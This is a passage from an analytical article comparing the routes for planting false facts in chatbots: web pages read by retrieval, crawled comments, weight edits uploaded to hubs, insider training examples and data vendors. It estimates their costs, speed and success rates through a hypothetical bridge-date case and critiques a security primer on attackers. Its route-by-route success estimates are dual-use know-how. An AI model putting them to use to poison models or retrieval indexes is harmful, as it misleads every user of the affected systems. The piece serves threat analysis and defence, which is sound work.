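| Developer's insider | Permission to change the prompt, training data or weights | $16–80 for documents, plus the employer's computing | Low for a prompt, high for training | Minutes for a prompt; weeks or months for training (est.) | Until colleagues restore the prompt or replace the model | All users of the affected chatbot | Observed in use for prompts; shown in tests for weights |
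| Intruder | Stolen credentials or a security flaw | Unknown | High, unless someone has leaked a token | Depends on the system reached | Until the owner finds and reverses the change | Users of that system | Observed in use for websites; only argued for facts in weights |
| Crawled site | A page that a crawler collects | $0–100 a year (est.) | Low | About two to seven months for recent Claude models (est.) | At least a year for Fable 5.1 (est.) | Users of every model trained on the page | State media text observed in a model; one obscure fact not tested |
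| Data vendor or annotator | A contract or job | Nothing, since the buyer pays | Moderate | Months (est.) | As long as the model stays in use | All users of the buyer's model | Shown in tests |

### Access, speed and permanence

Anyone can publish a web page, upload a model or write a comment for a crawler to find. Success then depends on how the search operator ranks the page, whether anyone downloads the model, or whether the developer's filters keep the comment. An insider can avoid much of this uncertainty but must first be hired, and colleagues may check the work.

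The insider also risks a larger penalty. ByteDance sued its former intern for 8 million yuan, whereas an anonymous commenter may lose only an account. According to The Star, GEO services aren't illegal in China, though mass-producing false reviews may break the rules. The cheapest routes therefore tend to carry the smallest penalties.

A retrieved page can change a model's answer within hours, but the answer can change back almost as quickly if the page comes down or better sources outrank it. Training on the page takes months to have an effect, but deleting the page doesn't change a model already trained on it. Anthropic doesn't plan to retire Fable 5.1 before September 1, 2027, so a false fact in its weights could last at least a year after release if nobody corrects it. Releasing a corrected model wouldn't immediately remove the old one. For example, Anthropic still offers Fable 5 alongside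 Fable 5.1 and doesn't plan to retire it before June 9, 2027.

Privileged access can be fast. Someone who can edit the system prompt can affect every conversation within minutes, though a colleague can undo the change just as quickly. A search operator can act with similar speed and reach, and an outsider would find the change much harder to see.

### Tarrowby Bridge by four routes

Suppose someone wants chatbots to say that Tarrowby Bridge opened in 1927 instead of 1934. For each probability in the chain, the table gives the closest published rate. None of the experiments used a bridge, and they tested different models, so the rows show where the uncertainty lies and are not a ranking.

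| Route | Enters | Survives filtering or ranking | Reaches the answer process | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Unknown | 62%, including adoption | Unknown | Included in the 62% |
| Hub upload | Close to 100% | Close to 100% until someone reports the file | Unknown, probably very low | 42–49% for a reworded question |
| Insider's training examples | Unknown | Unknown | Close to 100% after release | 93% for invented creatures |
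| Comment on a crawled page | Unknown | 4% in an open dataset, once captured | Unknown for closed models | Unknown |

For the web page, the 62% is PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original Natural Questions collection. If we use the invented figures from the first worked example, 0.6 for being indexed and 0.8 for reaching the context, the result is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.62 ≈ 0.30

This could be much lower with a real search engine. The main unknown is whether it would rank a new page about the bridge as highly as the experiment's retriever ranked its planted texts.

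The hub uploader can be fairly confident about everything except finding users. The 42–49% comes from tests by Yang and colleagues of single ROME edits that planted false statements. *LOKI* reports higher rates for reworded questions, 96% on Llama 3 and 77% on Mistral, so the result depends a good deal on the test. But suppose 1,000 people a year ask chatbots about the bridge and 1% of them use an app that runs the altered file. Both numbers are invented, and 1% is generous. At a 45% adoption rate, the upload would cause

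1,000 × 0.01 × 0.45 = 4.5

wrong answers a year. The web page, at 30%, would cause about 300 if it worked equally well in every chatbot. The upload would do better only in a place where everybody uses the altered model, such as a school that has installed it.

An insider who adds training examples can reach all 1,000 people. The 93% chance comes from Hillel and colleagues' test with 2,000 training examples. The bridge is almost as obscure as the creatures invented for that test, but a real fine-tuning set would probably be larger, and the developer may check it. If the insider's coworkers caught half of such attempts, the chance would fall to about 47%. No one has published how often coworkers catch them.

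The commenter has the hardest task. At the 4% rate, getting 100 comments into an open dataset would take about 2,500 attempts. In Sutradhar and Roger's fine-tuning tests, 100 documents per false fact raised the belief rate only 20 percentage points above the rate with one document. Fine-tuning also gives each document more influence than a comment has among billions of pages.

### The capital of France by the same routes

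The web page and the crawled comment are effectively useless for planting the claim that Lyon is the capital of France, because a vast number of pages name Paris.

The hub upload and the insider's change remain possible, since a weight edit doesn't have to compete with those pages. But users would notice the wrong capital of France much sooner than the wrong year for a bridge, and the developer or hub could then remove the altered model.

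Well-known facts are less protected in a private index. A firm's files may contain no document that states the capital of France, so one false memo could be the only passage its chatbot retrieves on the subject. Most models in Jeripity Venkata's experiments followed a lone false passage even on a famous subject. The search would still have to return the memo, and the chatbot might answer such a simple question without searching.

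### One page, two routes

*LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) describes how propagandists can flood public sources with fabricated stories, which then reach models through training or retrieval. The propagandists don't need to choose between the two routes. Hershkovitz adds that if a developer later trains on the sources its system retrieves, a false claim can move from the search results into the weights.

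Suppose that in March 2026 someone published a page that gave the date as 1927, then removed it in July. Chatbots could have retrieved the page for up to four months. Anthropic's crawler could also have collected it before Fable 5.1's June cutoff, and the model came out in September, two months after the page was removed. If the page passed the filters and the model learned the date, the effect of training on it could last three times as long as the page was online.

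The chance that at least one route works for a given user is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P_retrieval) × (1 − P_training)

if the two are independent. They often aren't, since a page with many links is easier for both a search engine and a training crawler to find.

A Wikipedia edit can also work through both retrieval and training, because a chatbot can read the live article and a developer can download a snapshot for training. Inside a company, an employee's false memo could mislead the internal chatbot today and enter the fine-tuning data later. Corrections can use both routes too. If the county survey's owner puts a clear account of the 1934 opening online, the page can improve today's search-based answers and the next model.

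### When the search and the weights disagree

A false year in the weights has less effect if the chatbot finds the parish history. Let *w* be the chance that the weights alone produce 1927, *s* the chance that a search supplies the true account with no false one, and *f* the chance that the model follows it. If the model otherwise falls back on its weights, then

P(1927) = w × (1 − s × f)

If w is 0.45 (from the editing tests), f is 0.95 (from experiments on unedited models) and s is 0.6 (an invented value), the chance falls from 45% to about 19%. The search would hide more than half of the edit's effect, but the edit would still be there whenever the search failed.

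Because models tend to follow supplied text, a model that learned the correct date, 1934, may still answer 1927 if the search returns only the false page. If the search returns both accounts, the model will probably follow the one that agrees with its training. A false year in the weights could therefore lead a model to follow the false page over the parish history. This suggests that planting the claim by both routes could work more often than the rate for either route alone implies, but none of the experiments here tested that combination.

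A developer can make false passages less effective by telling the model to rely more on its own knowledge, but that would also make any error in the weights harder to correct through search.

### Is the barrier to entry low?

In his 2026 primer for the Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz argues that the barriers to entry are "remarkably low", even for people with few resources. He sorts the people behind poisoning into eight classes, which the last column below matches to the routes.

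| Class | Motives in the primer | Routes most open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Geopolitical advantage, disruption | All of them, including recruiting insiders |
| State-aligned proxies | Deniability, profit, political alignment | Web pages, hub uploads, vendor contracts |
| Insiders | Grievance, coercion, recruitment by outsiders | A developer's systems, a private index |
| Corporate competitors | Sabotage, commercial advantage | Web pages, data vendors |
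| Cybercriminals | Fraud, selling data | Web pages, intrusion |
| Supply-chain actors | Exploiting distribution, sometimes unknowingly | Hub uploads, training data |
| Hacktivists | Protest, protecting their own work | Crawled sites |
| Low-resource actors | Curiosity, opportunism, activism | Web pages, comments, hub uploads |

These classes describe who people are and what they want, and the same person can often use several routes. The list leaves out search operators and developers' owners, who can change the most answers with the least resistance. This omission makes sense in a primer about attackers, but the low barrier for outsiders doesn't make them the most powerful group.

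The claim is right about the cost of trying. Three of the routes cost less than $100 and require no permission, and people without the skills can hire a GEO firm. Hershkovitz also says the barrier is often lower than for conventional cyber operations, which is fair because publishing a page is easier than breaking into a network.

Changing an answer is harder. He supports the claim mainly by arguing that a few hundred poisoned samples can sometimes alter a model's behaviour, citing the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues. They planted a backdoor, which clean text didn't contradict. Caixin Global relies on the same result when it warns about false information for investors, but the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents can change what a model says about a company's profits.

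The primer's four main cases also vary in strength as evidence. Twitter users changed the output of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but researchers disagree about the Pravda network's effect on chatbots. The other two cases, on web datasets and on doses of the drug warfarin, are research studies.

For paid annotators, Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25–35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that 3–5% of annotators acting together could significantly change a model. Coordinated errors are more dangerous than careless ones because careless errors are less likely to agree. But organising one in every 20 or 30 annotators, and getting them assigned the right questions, is much harder than opening an account.

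The best defence of his claim is that cheap attempts allow many failures. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, 69 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50

A GEO firm that posts through thousands of accounts can easily make that many, but one ranking change or spam filter could stop them all.
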